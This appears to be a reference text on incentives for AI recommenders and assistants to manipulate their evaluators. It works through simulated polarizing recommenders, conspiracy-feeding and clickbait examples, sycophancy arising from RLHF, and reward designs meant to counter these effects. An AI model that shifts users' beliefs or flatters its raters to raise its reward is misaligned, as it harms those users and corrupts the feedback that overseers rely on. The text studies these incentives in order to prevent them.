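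The recommender learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward from each action in each state. Each training episode began with a randomly chosen user, and the discount factor was 0.999. Commercial researchers favour deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Evans and Kasirzadeh wanted a method proven to converge to the optimal policy, because deep Q-learning might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. The proof fits this setup less well than they suggest, because it assumes that the state contains everything relevant, and the recommender's counts leave out the order of the clicks.

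After training, they ran 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, the recommender's behaviour had three phases:

- Profiling: for roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had.
- Polarizing: in the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked on them.
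- Harvesting: in the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often.

With right-wing users, the recommender did the reverse. The polarization rule does not apply to centrists, and the recommender mostly gave the centrist user what they had preferred from the start. It had therefore learned to polarize users only when doing so increased its reward. Repeated retraining led to much the same policy.

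Evans and Kasirzadeh then tested four users who had not appeared in training, two of them extreme partisans and two partisans with little interest in centrist posts. The same three phases appeared. The recommender does not use a user's identity. It looks up the counts of posts and clicks in its table, so a new user with a similar record gets similar recommendations.

The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary learning method can discover how to increase its reward by changing users, without being instructed to change them. It does not show that real users respond in this way, because Evans and Kasirzadeh built the response into the simulation. It also does not test the effect of delay, because the simulated users click immediately and their polarization never fades.

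### When an opposing post pays for itself

The polarization rule makes it possible to calculate how far ahead a recommender must look before tampering pays. Suppose a user clicks on posts from their own side with probability q and on opposing posts with probability o. Recommending one opposing post costs q − o expected clicks now. It also raises the probability of a click on each later post from the user's own side by (p − 1)q, until the cap intervenes. If m such posts follow, the opposing post has paid for itself when

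m(p − 1)q ≥ q − o, which means m ≥ (1 − o/q)/(p − 1).

For the strong left user, q is 0.4 and o is 0.1, so m must be at least 0.75/(p − 1). Evans and Kasirzadeh's formal definition specifies only that p averages more than 1, so the table below tries three values. The figures are this reference's own calculations and assume that p is constant and that the recommender knows the user's type from the start. They ignore discounting because a factor of 0.999 makes little difference over 30 steps.

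| Factor p | Later posts needed to repay one opposing post | Best number of opposing posts out of 30 | Expected clicks with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 15 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 1.1 | 8 | 7 | 18.0 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 19.9 |

The opposing posts come first in each case. A recommender that shows this user only left-wing posts expects 12 clicks, so Δ is about 2, 6 and 8 clicks respectively. With p = 1.1, an agent that looks fewer than eight posts ahead has no reason to show an opposing post. This helps explain why the trained recommender polarized users in the second quarter but had stopped by the second half.

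Evans and Kasirzadeh also compared their recommender with a crude baseline that recommended posts at random for the first third of the episode and then always chose the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They conclude that other policies can do about as well without exploiting tampering, and they find it more worrying that the learning algorithm still converged on tampering.

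However, the comparison doesn't show that tampering was worth little. Evans and Kasirzadeh note that the baseline sometimes polarizes users by chance. Ten random posts include 3.3 opposing ones on average. With p = 1.1, a baseline that then chose the right source for the strong left user would get about 13.3 clicks, compared with 10 if opposing posts had no effect. About a quarter of its clicks would therefore come from accidental polarization. Measuring what tampering added would require comparing the recommender with an agent that never shows opposing posts.

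### Side effects and restraint

Accidental polarization raises the question of whether influence counts if the agent gains nothing from it. The table shows how the definitions differ for three agents, assuming that random behaviour changes the user and that recommending news counts as inaction.

| Agent | Influence incentive | Instrumental control incentive on the user's state | Exploited user tampering |
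|---|---|---|---|
| Earns reward for acting at random | Yes | No | No |
| Values only the present click and recommends clickbait | Yes | No | No |
| Values later clicks too and recommends news to keep the user's trust | No | Yes | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues describe the first agent, whose objective rewards only entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. It would show Bob conspiracy content on about half the steps, and he would spend about half his time as a believer. Every optimal policy has this effect, so there is an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition. But the reward depends only on how the agent chooses, and Bob's beliefs have no effect on it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from instrumental control incentives.

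Δ can also be positive when none of the reward comes from changing Bob. The random agent earns one bit per step, the entropy of a fair choice between two actions. Over ten steps it earns 10 bits while inaction earns none, so Δ is 10 bits. Repeating the calculation with a Bob who cannot change gives the same result, which shows that the agent's influence on Bob is a side effect.

The clickbait agent is a less contrived example. Clickbait gets more clicks now than news does, but it reduces the user's trust in the site. An agent that values only the present click recommends clickbait. The lost trust affects only later clicks, which this agent does not count, so it would recommend the same posts to a user whose trust never changed.

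The third agent shows that the causal definitions do not always identify the behaviour people worry about. It recommends news because clickbait would reduce the user's trust and therefore later clicks, and it treats the user exactly as the inaction policy would. But if clickbait did not reduce trust, the agent would recommend it, so the agent technically exploits user tampering under Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. It also has an instrumental control incentive, since its reward depends on how its recommendations affect the user's trust.

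Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose the broader definition. Much earlier work tries to keep agents from gaining reward through influence, assuming that influence that is only a side effect is generally less harmful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, and they cite a simulated recommender from that literature as a counterexample. Whether the agent gained reward makes no difference to the user, but it matters to a designer because further training tends to strengthen influence that brings in reward, while a side effect grows only if it happens to accompany other behavior that does.

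Changing when the agent is judged can turn a side effect into something that affects its reward. If the site asked users a week later what they thought of each article, disappointed readers would rate clickbait lower. The recommendation would then affect the user's trust, which would affect the reward for that same recommendation. Even the agent that values only one reward would have a reason to care about the user's trust, and it could raise its rating by recommending news.

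## How the incentive changes as the horizon grows

Lengthening the optimization horizon H can raise or lower an agent's incentive to influence its evaluator. A recommender that values only the present click shows clickbait, while one that also values later clicks shows news. A longer horizon has the opposite effect on Bob's agent, which leaves him alone when it optimizes over one step but makes him a conspiracy theorist when it optimizes over ten.

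To isolate the effect of H, we assume that the evaluator judges each action immediately, using the preferences they have at that step (real-time reward, with d = 0). This assumption matters because under final reward, the agent gets more reward by influencing Bob even at H = 1. We calculated the worked figures that have no named source.

### Why researchers disagreed about myopic agents

Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier disagreement about whether short horizons prevent influence incentives. Krueger and colleagues (2020) and Carroll with other co-authors (2023) argued for keeping systems myopic to avoid these incentives. But Farquhar and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues gave examples of agents that have them with a one-step horizon. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, suggested in a 2019 talk that lengthening the horizon can remove some of them.

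All of these positions can be right, because a longer horizon has three separate effects:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent can't carry out a plan that takes twenty steps in an episode of ten.
- It gives influence time to repay its cost. Changing someone often means accepting lower ratings for a while, and a short episode may end before the higher ratings make up for them.
- It brings later costs into the calculation. If influence eventually annoys people or drives them away, an agent with a short horizon ignores that loss.

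The first two effects favour short horizons and the third favours long ones. A given kind of influence may show any combination of them.

The horizon's effect on which plans are possible is the least certain in practice. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent can't try a twenty-step plan during training if its horizon is shorter than twenty steps, so training can't reward the plan. This is true if H is the length of an episode and the evaluator starts afresh each episode. If H is a planning depth and the same user stays on, an agent that looks only one step ahead can still change the user over twenty steps, one attractive post at a time, without planning to.

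Training data can restrict an agent too. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that maximises discounted reward over a sequence of recommendations but learns only from records of what another policy recommended. It reweights those records according to how likely its own policy would have been to make the same choices. Reweighting can't add sequences missing from the records, so such a recommender has little evidence about slow forms of influence that the other policy never exerted.

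### When influencing Bob pays

In Bob's case, the later gains from influence outweigh the initial loss if the horizon is long enough. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each of the other H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Inaction earns 10H, so the difference, Δ, is 90H − 200.

| H | Always influence | Always inaction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −110 |
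| 2 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | 700 |

Influence yields more reward than inaction from H = 3 onward, and each further step adds 90 to the incentive. This is consistent with the main text of Carroll and colleagues' paper, which places the change at horizons greater than 2. However, a table in the appendix lists Bob's case as an example of influence that is optimal at every horizon. That is wrong for Bob's rewards, because inaction yields more at H = 1 and H = 2.

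Discounting gives a similar result. If the interaction never ends, influence is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and inaction is worth 10/(1 − γ). Influence is worth more when

−100(1 − γ) + 100γ > 10, which means γ > 0.55.

Influence breaks even at γ = 0.55, where the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is about 2.2 steps. When the number of steps is fixed, it also breaks even at 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. These break-even points match because Bob's entire loss comes in the first step, so only the steps' total weight matters.

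These thresholds apply to an agent that starts with natural Bob. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he gives +100 for more conspiracy content and −100 for inaction, so even a myopic agent keeps him influenced. If a company trained an agent with H = 10, noticed that Bob had become a conspiracy theorist and shortened the horizon to one step, the new agent would leave a new user alone but continue to feed Bob conspiracy theories.

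### The general break-even point

Influence usually takes more than one step. Suppose that it costs the agent c per step for k steps, compared with inaction, and then gains it g per step for as long as the interaction lasts. With a fixed end and no discounting, the gain exceeds the cost when

g(H − k) > ck, which means H > k(1 + c/g).

With discounting and no end, the total cost is c(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) and the total gain is gγ^k/(1 − γ). Influence then pays when

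γ^k > c/(c + g).

For Bob, k is 1, c is 110 (the difference between +10 and −100) and g is 90 (the difference between +100 and +10). The right-hand side is 110/200, or 0.55, as before.

The same formula fits the simulated users whom Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender polarized. For the strong left user and a polarization factor of 1.1, showing one right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and adds 0.04 to each later left-wing post. This increases total discounted clicks only if γ is above 0.3/0.34, or about 0.88, and their recommender used 0.999.

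The next table gives k, the longest period of lower reward for which influencing the evaluator still benefits the agent overall. It compares fixed horizons with discount factors that have the same effective horizon.

| Gain per step compared with cost per step | H = 10 | γ = 0.9 | H = 100 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Equal | 4 | 6 | 49 | 68 |
| Nine times | 8 | 21 | 89 | 229 |

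An agent with γ = 0.9 can benefit from influencing its evaluator even when the influence takes 21 steps and the agent's effective horizon is 10. Steps after the tenth still carry about 35% of the total weight, which is enough to make the influence worthwhile if the eventual gain is large. A designer who wants to rule out slow influence therefore can't treat a discount factor as a cut-off at its effective horizon.

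The formula also assumes that the evaluator stays. If 5% of users leave at each step and bring no further reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as though γ were 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. When the agent later gains as much reward per step as it first gives up, the longest period of losses worth accepting falls from 68 steps to 11. An agent therefore has more reason to accept early losses to change its users' behavior if those users tend to stay, even when the discount factor used in training is the same.

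### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their theorem covers a finite DR-MDP with these properties:

- The evaluator has two possible states, natural and influenced, and starts out natural.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The evaluator becomes influenced only if the agent takes a particular action in a state that it can reach.
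- An influenced evaluator never becomes natural again.

The theorem compares policies by their long-run average reward, which is the total real-time reward over h steps divided by h, as h grows without limit. If some policy earns a higher long-run average from the influenced evaluator than any policy can earn while leaving the evaluator natural, every optimal policy influences the evaluator once H is large enough.

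The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, influences the evaluator and then behaves in the way that earns the higher average reward. Any reward lost up to and including the act of influence is a fixed sum, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon h grows. The policy's advantage in total reward over any policy without influence eventually exceeds a fixed amount per step, so it grows in proportion to the horizon.

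One step of the published proof needs repair. Carroll and colleagues find a sufficient horizon for each policy that avoids influence and take the largest, reasoning that there are finitely many such policies. But an optimal policy in a fixed-length episode may depend on how many steps remain, and the number of these step-dependent policies grows with H. The theorem still holds. With finitely many states and deterministic outcomes, any long path consists of loops plus a leftover stretch that never repeats a state. No loop without influence can exceed the best long-run average, and the leftover stretch adds at most a fixed amount.

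The theorem does not give a figure for "large enough", but the same reasoning yields a rough one. If influence first lowers total reward by D and then raises it by an average of G per step, it increases total reward once H exceeds about D/G. For Bob, D is 200 and G is 90, so D/G is about 2.2 steps. If Bob enjoyed the content only slightly more than inaction, so that G was 0.1, the same initial loss would take more than 2,000 steps to recover. Carroll and colleagues' result would apply to both cases, although an assistant might never have 2,000 conversations with one user.

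Bob falls outside the theorem because he reverts to his natural state when the agent stops. The conclusion still holds for him, since the agent can keep him influenced by continuing. But suppose Bob reverted after one influenced step, whatever the agent did. The agent's rewards would alternate between −100 and +100, averaging 0 per step, and inaction would be better at every horizon. If he reverted after two influenced steps, the rewards would repeat as −100, +100 and +100, averaging 33 per step, and influence would again be better in the long run. When influence is reversible, the long-run average has to include the reward lost in renewing it.

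The agent needs a higher γ to benefit from influence when its attempts can fail. If each attempt to convert natural Bob succeeded with probability p, and he otherwise stayed natural, influence would benefit the agent when γ exceeds 110/(110 + 90p). This threshold is 0.55 for p = 1 and about 0.92 for p = 0.1, so at the lower probability only an agent that gives considerable weight to the future has an incentive to influence him. The threshold would rise further if the evaluator might drift into the influenced state without the agent's help, because the agent would gain less by acting.

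### Influence that starts and stops paying

As H increases, a particular kind of influence can pass through three conditions, which Carroll and colleagues call optimality regimes:

- impossible, because the agent doesn't have enough steps to bring it about;
- possible but unprofitable, because inaction or some other policy earns more;
- optimal.

As the horizon grows, influencing the evaluator can switch back and forth between unprofitable and optimal. Once it becomes possible, it remains possible, because an agent with more steps can still do everything it could do with fewer.

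Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible, to possible but suboptimal, to optimal as the horizon grows. This is plausible, but they have no measurements of real systems to support it. They also list twelve possible sequences of up to four stages and call the list exhaustive, but their own rules allow three more. One is influence that is optimal at the shortest horizon, then suboptimal, then optimal again.

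One of their examples goes through four stages. At the first step, the agent has to choose between influence and inaction, and it must keep to that choice for the whole episode. A natural evaluator gives 1 for inaction and −10 for influence. The evaluator changes only after two steps of influence and then gives 11 − s at step s, counting the first step as zero. The rewards for influence are therefore −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. For H of 2 or more, the total is

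−½H² + 11½H − 41.

Inaction earns H.

| H | Influence | Inaction | Condition of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Impossible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Unprofitable |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Unprofitable |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Optimal |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Optimal |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Optimal |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Unprofitable |

The boundaries are at H = 2, 6 and 16. (Carroll and colleagues' table of settings gives the reward as 10 − s, but their worked calculation uses 11 − s, which is what produces these boundaries. With 10 − s, influence would earn more than inaction only from H = 7 to H = 12.)

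A designer who tested this agent with episodes of five steps and of twenty steps would find no incentive to influence the evaluator, because the incentive appears only at lengths between those two. Testing a short and a long horizon therefore doesn't establish that the horizons in between are safe.

The agent switches back to inaction at H = 16 only because it must commit at the start. Suppose it could begin influencing the evaluator at any step, and the evaluator's enthusiasm declined from the moment the influence began. In a 100-step episode, the agent could do nothing for 90 steps and influence the evaluator for the last ten, earning 90 + 24 = 114, compared with 100 for inaction throughout. Influence would be optimal at every horizon of six steps or more, because the agent could always time it so that the episode ended before the losses arrived.

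Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the best choice alternates forever as the horizon H grows. Influence earns 1 at every step. Inaction earns a small amount ε, between 0 and 1, at the first step, and then its rewards alternate between 2 and 0. With ε = 0.5, the totals for horizons of 1 to 5 steps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for influence, and 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5 for inaction. Influence is optimal whenever H is odd, and inaction whenever H is even.

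The theorem about long horizons doesn't determine which choice is better here, because both have a long-run average of 1. The incentive is also small, since Δ never exceeds half a point when ε = 0.5, however long the episode. Replacing the fixed end with discounting removes the alternation, because the difference in value becomes 1/(1 + γ) − ε. With ε = 0.5, this is positive for every γ below 1, so influence always has the higher value. Carroll and colleagues think such alternation is very unlikely in practice. The example mainly shows that no general rule links a longer horizon to more or less influence.

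### Clickbait and the last step

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that a longer horizon discourages, because it leaves users disillusioned with a site. To illustrate with invented rewards, an agent earns 10 for showing news to a trusting user and 15 for showing clickbait. Once the user is disillusioned, news earns 2 and clickbait earns 0, and the user never regains trust. A myopic agent shows clickbait because 15 is more than 10. If the agent keeps interacting with the same user, however, clickbait earns it 15 once and then at most 2 per step, while showing only news earns 10 per step.

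An agent that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 25, while clickbait followed by news earns 17. If H is a planning depth, the agent puts news first in every new plan, so it never shows the clickbait. If H is the length of an episode, the agent shows clickbait at the last step, because the loss of trust comes after the episode ends. Carroll and colleagues' tables of optimal policies show the same difference.

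Lengthening the horizon from one click to one visit moves clickbait to the end of the visit but doesn't remove the incentive to use it. A recommender that treats each visit as a separate episode has a last step on every visit, so the clickbait recurs each time, even if it is only one step in 100. The user comes back disillusioned, and the recommender never learns that the clickbait at the end of the previous visit was the cause.

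Discounting without a fixed end avoids the problem, because there is no last step. The agent compares 15 + 2γ/(1 − γ) for clickbait now with 10/(1 − γ) for news forever. Clickbait is worth more only if γ is below 5/13, or about 0.38.

### Removing clickbait, encouraging addiction

A system can usually influence its users in several ways, and each may become rewarding at a different horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that could use clickbait or encourage addiction. Clickbait is rewarding with a short horizon, but building an addictive habit takes longer, so a myopic agent wouldn't discover it. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore make addiction rewarding, and shortening it to prevent addiction may bring back clickbait.

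Whether there is a safe range in between depends on the size and timing of the rewards. In the invented example, suppose the site can also show posts that build a habit. The agent receives 6 per step for the first five steps and 14 per step from then on. That is 4 less per step than news at first and 4 more per step afterward, so building the habit is better than showing news when γ⁵ is above one half, or γ > 0.87. Clickbait is better than news when γ is below 0.38. Between 0.38 and 0.87, the agent does best by showing news.

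Suppose that the habit forms after a single step and the user then gives 22 per step. The agent still gives up 4 at first, but it then gains 12 per step, so encouraging the habit beats news whenever γ is above 4/16, or 0.25. Clickbait still beats news when γ is below 0.38. At least one of the two beats news at every discount factor, so the company can't remove both incentives by adjusting γ. It would have to change the rewards or take away some of the agent's options.

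### What YouTube reported in 2019

Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In their appendix, they also say that YouTube successfully tested the idea that a longer horizon would remove clickbait. They cite Chen's talk for both claims. The experiments that YouTube's researchers published around that time support a narrower claim.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct comparison. YouTube's existing system ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement it predicted for each. The researchers replaced that prediction with one of long-term engagement, which included later visits up to a fixed number of days ahead. They discounted later engagement by how much time had passed, regardless of how many visits came in between. The neural network's structure, its input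 data and the other predictions used in the ranking stayed the same, so it is reasonable to attribute differences in the results to the longer horizon.

For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users received the new recommendations. They spent significantly more time engaging with videos per session than users of the existing system did. Ie and colleagues don't report how much clickbait either group saw or whether users trusted the recommendations more. In their introduction, they say planning ahead could help a system probe a user's interests or improve satisfaction, but don't mention clickbait as the problem to solve.

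*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a second set of live experiments, by Chen and colleagues. One tested a statistical correction for learning from the choices of earlier recommenders when the system shows several videos at once. The correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. One would expect this result if people were clicking on fewer misleading titles, but a shift towards longer videos would look the same. The experiment also didn't compare horizons.

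Chen also described a purpose for YouTube's new algorithm that had little to do with clickbait. According to the New Statesman, she told a conference in February 2019 that it could "lead the users towards a different state" rather than recommend familiar content. The algorithm was meant to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site, according to the magazine. This kind of influence makes up for its initial losses later, so a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to use it.

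YouTube's published results therefore show that a longer horizon can increase engagement, but not why. Users might have stayed longer because the recommendations wasted less of their time, because the system had learned more about their existing interests, or because it had given them new interests or a stronger habit. Engagement time rises in each case, so telling them apart would have required measuring something about the users themselves, such as how much they trusted the recommendations or whether they wanted to watch less.

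## Present, later, earlier and counterfactual evaluators

The YouTube experiments changed how far ahead a recommender looked, but users' engagement still counted when it happened. A company can also keep the horizon fixed and change whose judgement counts. It can use the evaluator as they are when the agent acts, as they become later, as they were at the start, or as they would have been without the agent. (Worked figures in this section that have no named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

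### Asking Bob one step later

With immediate judgement, influencing Bob pays only from H = 3, because natural Bob gives −100 for the first piece of conspiracy content.

Now suppose the designers ask for each verdict one step later (d = 1). The agent has no further contact with Bob before he answers, so n is still zero. But the content has already influenced him by then, so he gives +100 for every piece, including the first. Over H steps, constant influence earns 100H. Inaction still earns 10H, because it leaves Bob natural.

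| H | Δ if Bob judges immediately | Δ if Bob judges one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −110 | 90 |
| 2 | −20 | 180 |
| 3 | 70 | 270 |
| 10 | 700 | 900 |

The delay adds 200 to the agent's gain from influencing Bob at every horizon, because natural Bob rates the content −100 and influenced Bob rates the same content +100. Natural Bob's low rating would have penalized the agent for changing him, but by the time the designers ask for a rating, Bob has already been influenced. A short horizon therefore no longer protects him, since even a myopic agent gains 90 by influencing him.

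Carroll and colleagues point out that final reward, where Bob judges everything at the end, has the same effect. In both cases, the influence on Bob has to last until he gives his verdict, and it would not last through a longer delay without contact.

### When the later evaluator objects

Clickbait works the other way. In the invented example from the discussion of horizons, a trusting user gives 15 for clickbait and 10 for news, while a disillusioned user gives 0 and 2. If the site counts the immediate reaction, one piece of clickbait earns 5 more than news. If it collects the rating one step later, the clickbait has disillusioned the user, who gives it 0, while a user shown news still gives 10, so clickbait earns 10 less.

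The delay also removes the incentive to end a visit on clickbait, which a longer horizon failed to do. Over ten steps with immediate judgement, nine pieces of news followed by clickbait earn 105, compared with 100 for news throughout. With a one-step delay, ending on clickbait earns 90. Under final reward it earns 18, because the disillusioned user also lowers the ratings of the nine earlier pieces of news to 2 each. Final reward likewise favours news throughout in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example.

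A short calculation separates Bob from the clickbait reader. For a single action, let v_N be the rating that the unchanged evaluator would give and v_I the rating that the influenced evaluator would give. If the evaluator would not have changed without the agent, then

- with immediate judgement, Δ = v_N(influence) − v_N(inaction);
- with judgement after the influence has worked, Δ = v_I(influence) − v_N(inaction).

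The delay therefore changes Δ by v_I(influence) − v_N(influence), which is how much the influence alters the evaluator's rating of that same influence. Delay strengthens the incentive when the influence raises that rating, as with Bob (+200), and weakens it when the influence lowers the rating, as with the clickbait reader (−15).

Influence can raise an evaluator's ratings without making them approve of it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the agent influences them, and 25 and 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both times. If they rate a single act of influence immediately, it earns 0, compared with 5 for inaction. If they rate it one step later, it earns 20, so a myopic agent gains by doing something that the person would reject both before and after being influenced.

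A user who has grown fond of an assistant might rate it more generously in this way. A developer could guard against this by asking the user which of two actions they prefer, since this person would choose inaction in either condition. This would not help Bob, who really does prefer the conspiracy content once influenced.

### The argument for hindsight

Developers have a good reason to want late judgements, which is that people usually know more later. Carroll and colleagues give the intuition behind final reward as the idea that people refine their wants and evaluations over time. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

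- The value of an action depends partly on its later consequences.
- By the time of the late judgement, the evaluator has learned about some of these consequences.
- This knowledge makes their judgement more accurate.
- No other change in the evaluator during the delay makes their judgement less accurate by as much.

If all four hold, the later judgement is the better one. The first is hard to dispute for, say, advice on a quarrel with a colleague, because such advice may sound wise and end badly. The second depends on whether the delay is long enough for the consequences to arrive and whether the user notices them. The third is usually true, although a user may blame good advice for bad luck.

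Influence threatens the fourth premise and can also corrupt the second, because the agent may have shaped what the evaluator has learned. Influenced Bob would say he values the content because he now knows things his earlier self did not, since being persuaded feels to him like learning. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, people whom an AI had just persuaded of a conspiracy theory also rated its arguments as strong.

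The value of a later rating therefore depends on where the user's new knowledge comes from. A month after the advice, the user may know that the colleague has started speaking to them again, which is evidence that didn't come from the assistant. If the user has instead spent the month hearing the assistant explain why the colleague is impossible, a late rating mostly measures how convincing the assistant was. The argument for hindsight is strong in the first case and weak in the second, even though the delay is the same.

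Even ordinary training involves a small delay. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chat assistants, annotators compare replies after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward. If a reply opens with flattery, the annotator has already been flattered when they judge it, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such training can produce sycophancy and deception. They also list the method under myopic reward. Both descriptions can be right, because the method resembles final reward if a step is part of a reply and myopic reward if a step is the whole reply.

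An agent that knows when it will be evaluated can also prepare the evaluator beforehand. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does not pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could push him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life. Under final reward, the optimal agent pushes him at every step except the last and then leaves him alone. Derek is therefore ambitious again when he gives his evaluation, and he approves of having written poetry even though he hated doing it.

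### Keeping the evaluator from the start

Bob's case suggests using initial reward instead. Natural Bob then judges all conspiracy content, and the agent does not influence him at any horizon. The next table gives Δ over ten steps for Bob, the clickbait reader and the person who becomes a generous marker.

| | Initial reward | Real-time reward | One-step delay | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
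| Bob | −110 | 700 | 900 | 900 |
| Clickbait reader | 50 | 5 | −10 | −82 |
| Generous marker | −5 | 135 | 150 | 195 |

Every column contains at least one positive number, so none of these four evaluation times removes the incentive in all three cases. Initial reward does worst with clickbait, because a trusting user gives it 15 and that opinion counts at all ten steps, long after the real user has stopped trusting the site. Initial reward gives up hindsight entirely, since an evaluator from the start can't object to consequences they haven't yet seen.

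Optimizing initial reward can also keep people as they were at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for the possibility that an advanced AI fixes a whole society's values in place. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts, the agent has an incentive to keep him one. If he happens to stop believing the theories, the optimal agent pushes him back. Asking Bob again every year would not necessarily help, because if the agent has kept him influenced, he will say he wants to stay that way.

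Carroll and colleagues give a gentler example in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or deliver the finished soup on plates, and doing either task makes them like that task more. Each soup brings 25 points, plus 1 for each onion if the person cares only about onions, or 1 for each plate if they care only about plates. A soup takes three onions and one plate, so a person who cares only about onions can get 2 more points from it than one who cares only about plates.

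The time of judgement can determine whether the robot has an incentive to change a person's tastes or to preserve them. If a person starts out caring only about plates, real-time or final reward gives the robot an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to love onions. Initial reward gives it an incentive to keep the person away from the onions, even when adding one would raise the score, because a person who came to like onions would later deliver fewer plates.

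An agent that optimizes the initial self's reward can still change the person. Derek's initial self wants to be a poet, so the agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the poet he becomes gives −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues note that the optimal policy would stay the same however unhappy the later self was.

In their example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An agent can get him to two units by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. Charlie's initial self rates one unit at −1 and two units at 0, so under initial reward the agent frightens him, even though the anxious Charlie who then drinks two units rates his situation at −5.

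Everitt, Hutter and co-authors proposed current-reward-function optimization in 2021 as a remedy for reward tampering. At each step, the agent plans as if the evaluator's present reward function would apply to the whole future. It gains nothing from making the evaluator easier to please, because its plans never include the ratings the changed evaluator would give. Carroll and colleagues describe one version of this design as essentially initial reward with a planning depth.

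Using the person's present judgement at each step avoids holding them permanently to their first opinions, but it makes the agent's behaviour inconsistent over time. The agent pushes Derek into poetry while he is ambitious, stops once he is unhappy, and pushes him again if he recovers his ambition. It shows a trusting reader clickbait because the reader's present judgement favours it, and shows them news only after they have lost their trust.

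### The evaluator as they would have been

People change without any help from an AI, and an evaluator frozen at the start cannot. Natural-shift reward tries to allow for this by using the evaluator as they would have been at each step if the agent had done nothing. In symbols, the agent maximises

E_π[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) ].

The actions and outcomes are real, but the evaluator states are those that would have occurred under the inaction policy. If an app kept a user playing chess after they would otherwise have lost interest, it would gain nothing from their enthusiasm.

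For Bob, this means that delay no longer affects the agent's influence over the evaluation. He would have stayed natural without the agent, so natural Bob judges the conspiracy content whether the designers use his state after one step or after thirty. The agent cannot alter that judgement, because the hypothetical Bob never saw the content.

The drawback is that the agent can't get credit for improving anyone. Without the personal trainer's influence, Diana would have stayed on the sofa, so tired Diana judges the trainer, and it never nudges her. Natural-shift reward also doesn't prevent all influence. Without the agent's influence, Derek would have remained ambitious and the reader would have remained trusting, so the agent still pushes Derek into poetry and shows the reader clickbait.

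Using a hypothetical evaluator also requires defining and estimating its preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would ideally define natural preference change as the change that would occur in a user who could see and process all available content. No data exist on such users, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random. They then train a neural network on records of what past recommenders showed and what users chose, and use it to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that no one has deployed.

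Their recommender earns reward from three equally weighted versions of each user: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would be if the recommendations had been random. The researchers tested it on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. The table gives the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

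| Whose preferences score the recommendations | Trained for present engagement only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| The user as they now are | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for engagement pleased only the users it had shaped. Training on all three versions of the users fixed most of this, and the pattern held when the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of the users. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would consider small. A recommender should also be expected to score well on measures it trained on. The more useful result is that the method can work without direct access to anyone's preferences, as long as the developer knows how preferences lead to choices. The researchers chose simulated users whom an ordinary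 recommender could manipulate, and they do not claim that real users change in the same way.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use causal diagrams to reach a similar idea. They divide the state into a robust part, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to an end. They call something delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs.

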